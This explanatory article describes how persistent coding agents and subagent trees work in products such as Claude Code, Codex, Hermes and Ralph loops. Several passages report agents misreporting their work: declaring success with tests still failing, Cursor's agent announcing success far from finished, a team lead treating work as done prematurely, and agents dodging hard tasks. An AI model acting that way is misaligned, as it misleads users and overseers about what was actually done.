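# Persistent AI agents that create subagents and work until a goal is met

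## From a single model call to a persistent team of agents

A persistent AI agent is a language model that ordinary software calls repeatedly, each time with the results of the model's last action, until the model has met a stated goal. Many can also start other agents and give them work. Programming is the largest use so far. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled nearly a million actions by agents built on the company's models, and almost half were for software engineering. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two widely used coding agents.

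A typical order to such a system is "migrate this module to the new interface; do not stop until every test passes". A module is a self-contained part of a program, and an interface is the set of functions through which one piece of software calls on another. Suppose a supplier has replaced its old functions with new ones, the module uses the old ones in forty places, and two hundred tests (small programs) check whether the module still works. The first half of the order gives the task. The second half is a persistence directive, an instruction to continue until the agent has met a stated goal. "Every test passes" is the completion condition, which must be true for the goal to count as met. How much work the order produces depends on the system built around the model.

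### The migration in four steps

On its own, a language model takes in text and generates tokens, which are words or fragments of words, until the answer ends and the call is over. Its context window is the maximum amount of text, input and output together, that it can take into account at once. Someone who pastes the module and the order into a chat box gets back an untested rewrite of all or part of the module. The instruction "Do not stop" can't keep the model working, because the call ends with the answer. The person then has to copy the code into the project, run the tests and come back with the errors.

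A scaffold, also called a harness, takes over that task. It is the ordinary software around a model that feeds it text, runs its actions and determines when to call it again. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in OpenAI's Codex. Each call to the model ends in either a message to the user or a request to use a tool, for instance to run a command and return its output. The scaffold runs the requested tool, appends the output to the prompt and calls the model again, repeating this until a call ends in a message. Everything from the user's prompt to that message is one turn, which can include hundreds of tool calls. An agent is a model in such a loop, where it chooses actions, receives their results and chooses again.

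Given the migration, the agent opens the files, edits the forty places, runs the tests, finds thirty failures and edits again. It may then end its turn with a message that 197 tests pass and the other three look unrelated. In the bare loop, that message returns control to the user. The prompt told the model not to stop, but the model could ignore that instruction.

Additional scaffolding can take this decision away from the model doing the work. In Claude Code, the user types a completion condition, and after each turn a small, fast model reads the conversation and judges whether the condition is met. A model or program that makes this judgment is called an evaluator. If it decides the condition isn't met, the scaffold starts another turn and passes on the evaluator's reason as guidance. If the condition requires all 200 tests to pass, an agent that has passed 197 goes back to work. Anthropic's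 *Keep Claude working toward a goal* lists migrating a module as its first example of suitable work. OpenAI's *Follow a goal* describes a similar command for Codex, and the cruder "Ralph loop" uses a script to restart an agent. Users can also set a budget, meaning a cap on turns, tokens, time or money, by adding a clause to the condition such as "or stop after 20 turns".

The remaining addition is a tool for starting other agents. The programmer Willison, in *Subagents*, describes a subagent as in effect a fresh copy of the agent, with a new context window and a prompt written by the parent agent. The parent calls it like any other tool, waits, and receives a report. An agent that creates subagents, assigns their work and combines their results is an orchestrator. Subagents may start subagents of their own, and the orchestrator and all its descendants form an agent tree. For the migration,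 an orchestrator might have one subagent list the forty places, give five places each to eight more, and start another to review the edits. Each of the eight starts with its own five places and whatever else the orchestrator put in its prompt. The condition "every test passes" now applies to their combined work, so none of the eight can establish it alone.

### What changes between the single call and the full system

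| | Single model call | Persistent agent with subagents |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Who decides to continue | The person, after every answer | The agent, or a scaffold with an evaluator |
| Actions between human decisions | None; the person carries out whatever the text proposes | Tens, hundreds or more |
| What state survives | Nothing, unless the person supplies it again | Edited files, notes, the conversation or a summary of it, subagents' reports |
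| What can change in the world | Nothing directly | Whatever the tools can reach |
| How many contexts exist | One | One for each agent |
| Who sees the whole | The person | Possibly nobody |

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) measures how many actions an agent takes between human decisions in ordinary use, based on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Each prompt led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. People made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, what counts as done) but only 20% of the execution decisions. The study includes only sessions in which a person took part, so its averages probably understate how much a persistent system does between human decisions. Anthropic's earlier study of turn length found the same skew. The median turn lasted around 45 seconds, while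 the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

Products let users remove two kinds of human decision separately. Claude Code's auto mode removes the request for approval before individual actions, and the goal command removes the need for a new prompt after each turn. A user who sets a goal but leaves approvals on may return to find the agent still waiting for permission to run the migration's first test.

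The model keeps nothing between calls. Bolin explains that Codex sends the whole conversation again with every request. When the conversation grows past a threshold, the scaffold performs compaction, replacing the earlier text with a shorter summary so that work can continue. The edited files don't depend on the conversation. If it vanished halfway through the migration, twenty converted call sites would still be in the project, and a new agent could continue from there.

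Those files are also the most obvious thing the agent can change in the world. For a coding agent, they are often the main output, and the closing message just reports that work has ended. What the agent can affect depends on its tools and on the sandbox, a restricted computing environment meant to contain its actions. In Codex, the sandbox that Bolin describes covers the built-in tool for running commands, but tools that the user connects from elsewhere need their own protections.

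### Persistence and subagents are separate features

Persistence and the use of subagents can each exist without the other. *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* (Choi, 2026) describes giving OpenAI's agent an empty project and asking it to build a design tool. The agent ran uninterrupted for about 25 hours, used about 13 million tokens and wrote about 30,000 lines of code. Choi mentions no subagents, and attributes the run's coherence mainly to four text files that the agent could reread: a specification, a plan with checks for each milestone, working instructions, and a log of status and decisions.

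Subagents without persistence are more ordinary. When Willison asked Claude Code for a small change to the way a web page highlights edits, it first sent a subagent to find the relevant code. The subagent reported back within seconds, and nobody had told either agent to keep working until a goal was met. OpenAI's programming interface has a separate setting for creating subagents. OpenAI's *Multi-agent* suggests one message for developers who want delegation only on request and another for those who want it whenever parallel work would help.

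The developer Nouri (2026), in *The rise and fall of Fable*, combined delegation and persistence in a single prompt. Nouri asked for a falling-blocks game, told the orchestrator to give each phase to a subagent with fresh context and have another subagent review the result, and added, "Do not stop until you are done and satisfied with the implementation." The run took 80 minutes and used seventeen subagents. By the end, the orchestrator had filled about 18% of its 272,000-token context window, while the subagents' contexts totaled roughly 767,000 tokens, nearly three times the size of that window. A single agent on a long job repeatedly fills its context window and has to compact it. Delegation moves most of the reading and trial and error into the subagents' windows, so the orchestrator can keep working for longer.

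Nouri's orchestrator received summaries of the work, so the one agent that had the user's whole order had seen little of the work directly. A complete account would require every agent's trajectory, which is the full record of its reasoning, actions and results, and someone with time to read all seventeen.

Combining persistence with subagents also removes a natural limit on the size of a run. A single agent that keeps working uses tokens at the rate of one agent, but a persistent orchestrator can add agents, which can add more. Nouri had asked for one review after each phase, but phase 2 got four, apparently nested, lasting 15.6, 11.6, 8.4 and 4.1 minutes. OpenAI's interface sets no fixed limit on how deeply subagents can be nested or on their total number in a run. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026) warns that its multi-agent workflows can start hundreds of agents and advises trying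 them on a small slice of the work first. The same guide gives a prompt that runs every hour without a person starting it. The prompt tells the agent not to stop until it has dealt with every new bug report, and calls for three parallel attempts at each fix and a further agent to judge them.

### AutoGPT and BabyAGI

Persistent loops and subagents existed before models could make good use of them. AutoGPT appeared on 30 March 2023 and BabyAGI on 2 April. Both were free programs that, as Latent Space's *The Anatomy of Autonomy* pointed out, involved no new model and called existing ones in an "infinite loop". A first prompt had OpenAI's GPT-4 turn a goal into a to-do list, and later prompts took the items one at a time. AutoGPT could already start other agents, and its continuous mode removed the need for approval at each step. Fortune (2023) suggested that BabyAGI could plan and run a campaign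 to win Twitter followers. The tests in Tom's Hardware's *Auto-GPT and BabyAGI Are AI’s New Hotness, But They Suck Right Now* went badly. AutoGPT worked for about 45 minutes on a small website for a fictional company and produced a privacy policy listing the data the company might collect, although it had been told that the company collected none. BabyAGI kept rewriting its list and starting again at the first item until the reviewer shut it down. Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (2025) attributes the failure to compounding errors. An early mistake took the model into situations unlike its training text, where another mistake was more likely, and a long loop gave these errors many chances to build up. Most users had given up by the end of 2023. Over 2024, AI companies shifted more of their training towards reinforcement learning, in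 which a model attempts tasks and receives feedback on whether it succeeded, and agents that could finish multi-step work followed. Persistent loops then returned in 2025 as prompts telling coding agents to keep going, and by mid-2026 mainstream products had goal commands and multi-agent workflows.

### Prompt, scaffold and training

An agent may keep working because its prompt asks it to, because its scaffold restarts it, or because its training inclines it to. Changing the prompt takes the least effort. OpenAI's *GPT-4.1 Prompting Guide* recommended a reminder to stop the model from "prematurely yielding control back to the user". OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* offered stronger wording, "Never stop or hand back to the user when you encounter uncertainty", and told the model to pick the most reasonable assumption, act on it and document it afterwards. These instructions work only to the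 extent that the model follows them, and the model still judges whether the work is done.

A scaffold with an evaluator does not rely on that judgement. If an agent announces success after 197 tests, the scaffold gives it another turn, whatever the agent thinks about the remaining three. But the scaffold cannot make the model do anything useful with that turn, so if the agent answers the evaluator for several turns in a row without using a tool, Anthropic's Claude Code ends the loop and returns control to the user.

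Training affects both how long a model can stay coherent and how readily it returns control to the user, and one can change without the other. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, GPT-6 Astra generally stays coherent over long tasks better than earlier models, but it is more likely to stop and ask a question when the answer could change the result. OpenAI regards this as better collaboration and supplies prompts for developers who would rather have the model persist. Astra is also trained to divide work among subagents, but it may do so less often than a developer wants, and OpenAI supplies a separate prompt to adjust that. Anthropic likewise trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, and in its usage data Claude Code stops to ask such questions over twice as often in the hardest work as in the simplest. An instruction to persist works against that training, so two models equally able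 to finish the migration can do quite different amounts of it unattended when given the same order.

OpenAI's sample persistence prompt for GPT-5 contains no exception for dangerous steps, although the guide separately advises developers to mark which actions are unsafe. The GPT-6 prompt tells the model to persist until the user's goal is complete, with an exception for actions that are "clearly destructive or irreversible".

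## How the loop keeps an agent working

When a turn ends, a persistent scaffold starts another one instead of waiting for the user as an ordinary scaffold does. The main designs differ in the text they use to start the new turn, how much of the earlier conversation they keep, and what makes them stop.

### The Ralph loop

The simplest design keeps none of the conversation and never stops by itself. The programmer Geoffrey Huntley named it Ralph, after Ralph Wiggum, a hapless boy in *The Simpsons*. DreamHost's *The Ralph Wiggum Loop, From First Principles* dates Huntley's first example to July 2025. Huntley, in *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"*, gives a one-line script that does the following:

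```
repeat forever:
    start a new agent with an empty context window
    give it the text of PROMPT.md
    wait for the agent to finish
```

Each agent starts with no memory of the previous ones, but progress accumulates because they all edit the same project. Huntley used the loop to build a programming language called CURSED, and every new agent began by reading the language's specifications and a to-do list named fix_plan.md. Huntley prompted each agent to choose the most important item, search the code in case an earlier agent had already done it, write what was missing, run the tests for that part, update the list and save the result to the project's version history.

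Huntley insists on one item per pass, at least early in a project, because the context window holds only about 170,000 tokens and results get worse as it fills. Starting each pass with a new agent avoids this, but each agent has to use tokens to reread the same specifications, which Huntley admits is wasteful. To save more of the window, the main agent hands searching and reading to subagents. The published prompt allows up to 500 of them, but only one may build the program and run its tests. By the time of that prompt, Huntley had raised the limit from one item per pass to ten.

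A new agent also can't know why an earlier one wrote a test. The prompt therefore includes an instruction to explain each test's purpose in its documentation, so that a later agent can decide whether to fix, change or delete the test. Another file, AGENT.md, holds what agents have learned about building the project, such as the right command when they tried several wrong ones first.

Mistakes accumulate in the files too. If an agent's text search misses an existing function, the agent may write it again. One of the CURSED specifications gave a keyword two conflicting definitions, and Huntley didn't notice for a month, by which time the agents had wasted a lot of work on it. Only the tests and Huntley can catch such errors. He watches the output and adds a sentence to the prompt when a mistake recurs. He often throws out the to-do list and has the loop write a new one from a separate planning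 prompt. Some mornings the project doesn't compile, and he has to either reset it to an earlier version or write new prompts to fix it.

Huntley recommends the Ralph loop for new projects and says there is "no way in heck" to use it on an existing code base, so the migration with forty places and 200 tests would be a poor job for it by his standard. The migration still shows how one agent hands work to the next. Suppose an agent converts the last of the forty places, runs the tests and gets 197 passes. It writes in the to-do list that three tests involving dates still fail, and exits. The next agent knows only what is in the files. It reads the note, finds two places where the module passes dates in the supplier's old format, corrects them, gets 200 passes and saves the result. The script then starts another agent, which finds an empty list and the same instruction to choose the most important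 item. The loop keeps starting agents until the user stops it.

### Stop hooks and the Ralph plugin

Anthropic turned Ralph into a plugin for Claude Code that uses a Stop hook. A hook is a command that Claude Code runs automatically at a fixed point in its operation. According to Anthropic's *Automate actions with hooks*, a Stop hook runs whenever Claude finishes responding, whether or not the task is complete. The hook can then send Claude back to work and give a reason. It doesn't run when the user interrupts Claude.

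Anthropic's *Ralph Loop*, which has nearly 200,000 installs, uses the hook to put the same prompt back into the session. The user can choose a completion phrase and an iteration limit, for example "DONE" and 10:

```
start a turn with the prompt
after each turn:
    if the agent has printed the completion phrase: stop
    if the loop has reached the iteration limit: stop
    otherwise: start another turn with the same prompt
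```

The phrase gives the agent a way to end the loop, which Huntley's script lacks. But the hook searches only for the phrase and doesn't check whether the tests pass. If the agent decides that the three failures are unrelated and prints "DONE" with 197 tests passing, the run ends there. If the agent follows its instructions and can't fix the failures, it never prints the phrase and has no other way to signal that it is stuck, so the iteration limit has to end the run. If the user sets neither a phrase nor a limit, the loop is endless, as in Huntley's script.

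The plugin also keeps the conversation from one iteration to the next, whereas Huntley's loop starts each iteration with a fresh one. Files and version history persist in both. According to wiggum.sh, a rival plugin, the agent is rereading the full history of its earlier attempts by iteration 20. wiggum.sh keeps the completion phrase and the limit but starts a new agent for each iteration. Huntley also has a video on why the Claude Code plugin "isn't it", and Dev Interrupted's interview with him, *Inventing the Ralph Wiggum Loop*, covers avoiding compaction as part of the technique.

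Instead of searching for a phrase, a Stop hook can run a script. For example, a user could have it run all 200 tests after every turn and keep the agent working until they pass. A Stop hook can also ask a model a question. An experimental type starts a subagent that can read files and run commands before deciding whether the agent may stop, with a default time limit of 60 seconds and up to 50 turns of tool use. By default, Claude Code overrides a Stop hook that has sent the agent back eight times in a row without the agent using a tool, but the user can raise that limit.

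### Claude Code's goal command

Claude Code's goal command, which Anthropic announced in *Week 20 · May 11–15, 2026* (2026), is a ready-made Stop hook that uses a model to decide whether the agent can stop. It lasts for one session. The completion condition can be up to 4,000 characters long and also serves as the first prompt.

```
start a turn with the condition as the prompt
after each turn:
    if a subagent or background command is still running:
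        skip the evaluation and wait for the result
    otherwise, ask the evaluator, which reads the condition and conversation:
        "met":          clear the goal and record success
        "impossible":   clear the goal and record failure
        "not yet met":  start another turn with the evaluator's reason
```

In the migration, the agent ends its turn by reporting that 197 tests pass and that the three failures look unrelated. Claude Code sends the condition and the conversation so far to the evaluator, by default one of Anthropic's small Haiku models. The test output in the conversation shows the three failures, so the evaluator returns "not yet met" with a short reason, perhaps that three date tests still fail. In the next turn the agent corrects the two dates and reruns the whole suite, and the output now shows 200 passes. The evaluator returns "met", and Claude Code clears the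 goal.

The evaluator judged both turns from the conversation alone, because it has no tools for running commands or opening files. If the agent had run the tests in the second turn but the result hadn't appeared in the conversation, the evaluator would have had no evidence that anything had changed. Anthropic therefore tells users to write conditions that Claude's own output can demonstrate.

The limit of eight turns without a tool also applies here. When the agent reaches it, the goal stays set, and evaluation starts again after the user's next prompt. If the user ends the session and reopens it later, Claude Code restores the goal but resets the turn count, the timer and the token count.

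### Deferred evaluation and check-ins

Subagents complicate the timing of the evaluation. Suppose the orchestrator has assigned five places to each of eight subagents and ends its turn while they work. An evaluator reading the conversation at that point would correctly return "not yet met", and the orchestrator might start redoing work already in progress. Claude Code avoids this by skipping the evaluation while any subagent or background command is running. When background work finishes, its result reaches the orchestrator as a new turn. Claude Code evaluates after the first turn that ends with nothing running.

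A stuck subagent could therefore hold up the goal indefinitely. After background work has kept the goal waiting for 30 minutes, Claude Code schedules a check-in, a message that lists the running tasks and prompts the orchestrator to read their output. The orchestrator should keep waiting for tasks that are progressing and fix or stop any that are stuck. The second check-in comes an hour after the first, and later ones come every two hours. Users can change the first interval, which changes the others in proportion, or turn check-ins off.

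Claude Code delivers a check-in at the end of a turn if it can. In an interactive session, it can also start a turn to deliver one, but at most three times before the user sends another prompt. Earlier versions had no such limit. With the default intervals and no other activity, the three check-ins come after half an hour, an hour and a half, and three and a half hours. If a subagent hangs at 10 p.m. and the orchestrator keeps waiting after each check-in, the last one comes at 1:30 a.m., and work on the goal may then stall until the user returns. In non-interactive runs, which a user starts with a single command and leaves to finish, a check-in can arrive only when a turn ends.

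### What Claude Code does after an error

A turn can also break off because of a technical error, before the agent has finished its message. The evaluator plays no part in these cases. Claude Code clears the goal if the user has to fix something first. It keeps the goal for other errors, and since version 2.1.269 it has handled those in interactive sessions according to whether trying again is likely to help:

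| Cause | What happens to the goal |
| :-- | :-- |
| Failed sign-in, no credit left, an unavailable model, or a conversation that compaction couldn't make short enough | Claude Code clears it, and the user has to set it again |
| Overloaded server or dropped connection | Claude Code retries up to three times, then pauses it |
| Rate limit, usage limit on the user's plan, or another hook that ended the turn | Claude Code pauses it until the user sends a message |

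There are two exceptions. In the desktop app and in cloud sessions, other software manages and restores the sign-in, so the goal stays active if sign-in fails. After a usage limit, the agent resumes without a message if the user's session is set to continue when the limit resets. These rules change quickly. In September 2026 Anthropic listed the same four causes for clearing a goal but left it active after every other failure.

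### Codex Goals

OpenAI had released a similar command two weeks before Anthropic. Willison (2026) reported it on 30 April in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal* and called it OpenAI's "own version of the Ralph loop". According to the Japanese technology site gihyo.jp (2026), the command left experimental status on 21 May. Codex version 0.133.0 turned it on by default the same day (Vaughan, 2026).

Codex has no separate evaluator. The agent doing the work decides whether the goal is met, and the surrounding software decides whether the agent gets another turn:

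```
store the goal: objective, status = active, budget, tokens used
when a turn ends:
    continue only if all of these hold:
        the status is still "active"
        no other work or user message is waiting
        Codex is not in plan mode
        the last automatic turn used a tool
    start a turn with the continuation prompt
during a turn:
    the agent may set the status to "complete" or "blocked"
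    if tokens used reach the budget:
        set the status to "budget-limited" and ask for a wrap-up
```

Codex stores the goal in a database record attached to the thread, which is OpenAI's name for one session with its prompts, outputs and tool calls. In *OpenAI Codex /goal 源码级剖析*, the blogger 60ke examines the source code and finds that the record holds the objective, a status, an optional token budget, and the tokens and time used so far. Shi argues in *Codex Source Dive (II)* that this record separates a goal from an ordinary prompt. A sentence in a prompt can disappear when the context changes or the program restarts, but Codex can restore a stored goal along with the count of tokens and time used.

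Codex starts another turn only when the thread is idle. If the user has typed a message, that message goes first. In plan mode, where Codex proposes work without carrying it out, goals don't trigger turns, because otherwise a request for a plan could turn into hours of execution. If the user interrupts, the goal pauses. According to Vaughan's *Goal Mode* (2026), versions from 0.133.0 on keep a paused goal paused when the user reopens the session, so that somebody returning for unrelated work doesn't restart an expensive run by accident.

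After one automatic turn without a tool call, Codex withholds the next until there is new activity, such as a message from the user. Claude Code allows eight such turns. The rule makes sense because an agent that hasn't used a tool can't have edited a file or run a test since the last turn. But neither product's check catches an agent that keeps using tools without making progress, such as one that reruns the same three failing tests every turn.

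In the migration, the first turn again ends with 197 passes. The agent hasn't marked the goal complete, and no user message is waiting, so Codex starts another turn. It inserts a hidden continuation prompt that repeats the full objective and the tokens used so far. The prompt instructs the agent not to redefine success as a smaller or easier task, which would rule out dropping the three failing tests. The agent corrects the two dates and runs the suite. Before marking the goal complete, the prompt requires the agent to treat completion as "unproven", work out the concrete requirements from the objective and check each one against the current state of the project. Finding no obvious remaining work isn't enough. The agent confirms from the test output that all 200 tests pass, as required, and marks the goal complete.

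The audit is an instruction to the same model that did the work, and that model decides what counts as sufficient evidence. OpenAI therefore overstates the arrangement when it describes it as letting "the evidence" decide whether the work is done. In its usage guide, OpenAI explains more plainly that Codex stops once "it's confident it has reached the stopping condition".

The agent may mark its goal complete or blocked, but only the user or the system can pause or resume it. Under the instructions, the agent may mark the goal blocked only after the same obstacle has recurred on at least three consecutive turns. According to the tool description that CSDN reproduces, work being hard, slow or uncertain is not a reason to do so. If the user resumes a blocked goal, the count starts again.

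If the token budget runs out first, Codex inserts a different prompt telling the agent to start no substantial new work, summarize its progress, name what remains and suggest a next step. An agent that runs out of tokens with 197 tests passing leaves the goal marked "budget-limited", with a note about the three date tests for whoever picks up the work.

60ke and Vaughan examined Codex between May and July. Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* lists version 0.169.1, dozens of versions later, on 18 November 2026. Details such as the three-turn rule may have changed since they looked, but the overall design matches OpenAI's own account.

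### How the designs differ

| | Ralph script | Ralph plugin | Claude Code goal | Codex goal |
| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Who judges completion | The user | The working agent | A separate small model | The working agent |
| What the judge can see | Whatever the user inspects | Everything the agent can reach | The conversation | Everything the agent can reach |
| Fresh context for each attempt | Yes | No | No | No |
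| What ends or pauses the run, other than success | The user | Iteration limit; the user | "Impossible" verdict; repeated turns without tools; errors; the user | "Blocked" status; one turn without tools; token or usage limit; the user |

Claude Code's evaluator didn't do the work, so it has no earlier claim that the three failures are unrelated to defend, but it can't check anything itself. The Codex agent can rerun the tests, but it is checking its own work. Some designs combine an independent check with access to the test results, such as a Stop hook that runs the test suite. Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, can do this too. Nous Research's *Persistent Goals (/goal)* describes a judge that sees even less of the work than Claude Code's, roughly the last 4,000 characters of the agent's final reply and a list of its background processes. But users can add gates, which are commands that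 must succeed before Hermes calls the judge. If the 200 tests are a gate, an agent with 197 passes goes straight back to work with the end of the test output as its next prompt, and no model has to interpret "looks unrelated". By default, a gate allows three retries before the goal pauses.

If the judge crashes or returns something unreadable, Hermes treats the result as "continue", so that a fault in the judge can't stop useful work. But while the judge is failing, only the turn limit, 20 by default, will stop useless work.

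The designs diverge most when the goal can't be reached. Suppose the supplier has removed one function without a replacement, so that one of the 200 tests can never pass. Huntley's script keeps starting agents until a person notices and stops it. The plugin runs to its iteration limit, if it has one, unless the agent prints the completion phrase even though the test still fails. Claude Code's evaluator can return "impossible" after the first turn, relying on the agent's description of the problem. Codex tells the agent to keep going until it has met the same obstacle on three consecutive turns. Claude Code is therefore quicker to give up on a hopeless migration, but also on a feasible one if the agent has described it badly.

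The goal commands in Codex and Hermes have been traced or compared to Ralph, but both continue in the same conversation instead of starting a new agent each turn, the part of Ralph that Huntley cared about most. When the Codex agent returns to the three date tests, it may still have the error messages and its own earlier reasoning in context, while a new Ralph agent has one line in a to-do list. This saves the Codex agent from investigating the failure again, but it also keeps any wrong idea from the first turn in context, such as the belief that the three tests are unrelated. When a long run fills the context window, Codex compacts the conversation, according to OpenAI's *Prompting*, whereas a Ralph agent would exit and leave the next one to read the files.

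## How an agent creates and directs subagents

An agent can also keep its own conversation and start a subagent, which does part of the work in a fresh context window. In March 2026, Willison (2026) described subagents as widely supported in coding agents. The basic way of starting one differs little between products.

### The delegation step

Delegation starts with a tool call:

```
orchestrator:  call the delegation tool with a written task
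scaffold:      open a new context window holding the task, the
               subagent's standing instructions and some project files
subagent:      act, see the result, act again ... write a final message
scaffold:      add the final message to the orchestrator's conversation
```

Suppose the orchestrator in the migration has read the supplier's guide and found the forty places, and the user has told it that one file must stay as it is. It now creates a subagent to convert five of the places. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, a new subagent in Claude Code normally starts with a system prompt (its standing instructions), the task message the orchestrator wrote, the project's instruction files and a snapshot of recent changes from the version history. It doesn't get the user's conversation or the files the orchestrator has read, so it has no information about the protected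 file unless the task message or the instruction files mention it.

A subagent has to rediscover or guess whatever the orchestrator leaves out of its task message. Nous Research's *Subagent Delegation*, the guide for the Hermes agent, gives "Fix the error" as an example of a bad message, which is useless to a subagent that hasn't seen the error. The guide's better version gives the file, the line, the text of the error, its probable cause, the project's location and the Python version. A usable message for the migration would name the five places, describe the old and new functions, mention the protected file and say which tests to run.

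The subagent might then read thirty files, try two conversions that fail and run the tests a dozen times. The orchestrator usually receives only the final message, perhaps "All five places converted, tests pass". This saves space in the orchestrator's context window, but the message leaves out the abandoned attempts and the test output. Claude Code and Hermes both save the subagent's full record to disk, and a Hermes orchestrator can open it while the subagent is still working. Doing so routinely would use up the context space that delegation had saved.

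The scaffold can add facts to a subagent's result without relying on the subagent's account. Hermes marks a result as truncated if the subagent ran out of its 250 tool-calling turns. It also names any background process that it shut down when the subagent finished, so the orchestrator doesn't rely on the subagent's claim that the process is still running.

Unlike other subagents, a fork starts with a copy of the whole conversation, so it would know about the protected file. Forking suits work that would take a long time to explain. It can also be cheaper than giving a fresh subagent the same material, because the model provider can reuse its earlier processing of identical text. However, the fork's context window starts out as full as the original. UK AISI's *Deep Agent*, which documents a scaffold from the British government's AI Security Institute, recommends forking while the parent is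 still well below its context limit. If compaction has already happened, the fork inherits the summary. OpenClaw's *Sub-agents*, the guide to an agent that people use through chat apps, warns against forking as a substitute for writing a clear task.

The orchestrator can keep working while a subagent runs. Claude Code, for example, starts subagents from the main conversation in the background by default. The orchestrator can send corrections to a running subagent, and it can usually resume a finished one with its history intact. Corrections can arrive too late. Hermes delivers them only between a subagent's steps, and if the subagent has already written its final answer, Hermes notifies the orchestrator that the correction had no effect.

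### One-off helpers and parallel batches

In the simplest arrangement, an agent creates one subagent to answer one question. Claude Code's built-in Explore subagent can search and read code but can't edit files. The orchestrator tells it how thorough to be and receives its findings, but can't resume it afterwards. Hermes has a review command that starts a subagent with the last ten messages between the user and the agent. Those messages exclude tool output, so the subagent has to open the files and run the code itself.

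In a parallel batch, the orchestrator hands out many similar tasks at once. Codex has an experimental tool for this, which OpenAI documented in May 2026. The user or the agent prepares a table with one row per task and an instruction with blanks for the row's contents, and Codex starts one subagent per row. For the migration, the table could have forty rows, each giving a file and a function call to replace. Each subagent must report exactly once. If one exits without reporting, Codex records an error in its row. The default time limit is 30 minutes per subagent.

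Giving each subagent in a batch only part of the material can prevent some errors. In an OpenAI API example, an orchestrator summarizes two software releases by giving each subagent the notes for only one. Neither subagent can then attribute a change to the wrong release, although the orchestrator still could when it combines their answers.

By default, Hermes returns the results of a batch in one message after the last task finishes, so one slow task delays the orchestrator's use of all the other results. Users can instead have each result delivered as soon as it is ready, but a batch of fifteen could then interrupt the orchestrator fifteen times, and Nous Research found that this fragmented long runs.

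### Nested trees and their growth

If subagents can create their own subagents, a large task can be split more than once. In OpenClaw's version, the main agent starts an orchestrator, which starts workers and combines their reports into one. Each agent receives reports only from the subagents it started, so the main agent gets the orchestrator's summary but not the workers' reports. Anthropic suggests this kind of nesting for tasks such as a code review in which the reviewer starts a separate agent to verify each finding.

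The number of agents grows quickly with depth. If every agent above the bottom layer starts *b* subagents, and there are *d* layers below the main orchestrator, the tree holds

1 + *b* + *b*² + ... + *b*^*d* = (*b*^(*d*+1) − 1) / (*b* − 1)

agents, for any *b* greater than 1. With *b* = 5 and *d* = 3, that makes 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156, of which 125 are in the bottom layer. Allowing each agent a sixth subagent would raise the total to 259, and adding a fourth layer would raise it to 781. With only one layer, the total is six.

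Most products therefore ship with a low limit on depth and another on the number of agents running at once:

| Default limits | As of | Layers of subagents | Running at once |
| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
| OpenAI's Codex | May 2026 | 1 | 6 open agent threads |
| OpenClaw | May 2026 | 1 | 8 in total, 5 per parent |
| Nous Research's Hermes | October 2026 | 1 | 10 |
| Anthropic's Claude Code | November 2026 | 3 | 20 |

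Users can raise all of these limits, though OpenClaw allows at most five layers. Hermes has no maximum depth, so cost is the practical limit. UK AISI's scaffold also allowed one layer by default in June 2026. According to Claude Fast's *Claude Code Nested Subagents*, Claude Code's subagents couldn't create their own until 9 June 2026, when an update allowed up to five levels. By November the default was three.

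A limit on simultaneous agents doesn't limit the total. Claude Code's default depth is just enough for the tree of 156, but its limit of 20 agents at a time would prevent the whole tree from running at once. If five subagents each tried to start five more, there would be thirty, and Claude Code would refuse the last ten. But there is no cap on the total over a session, so the others could start new ones as agents finished. OpenAI similarly warns that greater depth in Codex can turn a broad instruction to delegate into "repeated fan-out", and that a cap on open threads doesn't remove the cost. For example, an orchestrator that passes on the instruction "give each part to a separate agent" tells every layer below it to do the same.

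### Teams whose members message one another

In a tree of agents, two workers that need each other's findings normally have to go through their parent. Claude Code's agent teams let workers communicate directly. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes the feature as experimental, and it is off by default. A lead session starts the teammates and puts tasks on a shared list, and each teammate can claim the next task that doesn't depend on unfinished work. Every teammate has its own context window and mailbox, and can message any other by name. Teammates can't create more teammates.

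In one of Anthropic's examples, an app exits after one message, and the lead agent starts five teammates to find the cause. Each has a different theory and is told to try to disprove the others, because a single investigator tends to stop looking after finding one plausible explanation. Anthropic says the theory that survives is much more likely to be the real cause, but gives no measurements. By default, all five teammates run on the lead's model, so they may miss the same things and agree on a wrong answer.

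Direct communication uses more tokens and can create coordination problems. Anthropic advises starting with three to five teammates, even for fifteen independent tasks, and giving each one different files, because two agents editing the same file can overwrite each other's work. Teammates sometimes fail to mark a task as completed, which blocks the tasks that depend on it. The lead may start doing tasks itself instead of waiting for teammates, or treat the project as finished while tasks remain.

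### Cursor's successive designs

Cursor, which makes a code editor of the same name, tried several ways of organizing the agents it used to build a web browser. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin explains why the company abandoned each one.

The project began with one agent, running on Claude Opus 4.5, that wrote a plan and was repeatedly prompted to "keep going". It lost track of the work and often announced success when it was far from finished. Lin then had the agent divide the plan into pieces and manually started an agent for each. Output rose, but the results were little better because the agents could not communicate or give feedback on the project as a whole.

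The first true multi-agent design gave all agents equal roles and a shared file. Each agent read what the others were doing, chose some work and updated the file. An agent had to lock the file before editing it to prevent simultaneous edits, which made the other agents wait. Agents held locks for too long or failed to release them, so twenty agents produced only as much as one to three would. Removing the locks reduced the waiting but not the confusion. Because no agent was responsible for the whole browser, the agents also avoided difficult work and chose small, safe changes that were unlikely to conflict with other agents' changes.

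Cursor then separated the roles. A planner laid out the approach and the deliverables, an executor took responsibility for the plan and gave tasks to workers, and an independent judge decided afterwards whether to run another iteration. This solved many of the coordination problems, but each iteration now lasted until the slowest worker finished. If seven of eight workers finish in ten minutes and the eighth takes an hour, for example, the workers are busy for 130 of the 480 worker-minutes available, or about 27%. Planning everything in advance also caused delays, because some workers who discovered a problem with the plan carried on in a counterproductive direction until the next iteration.

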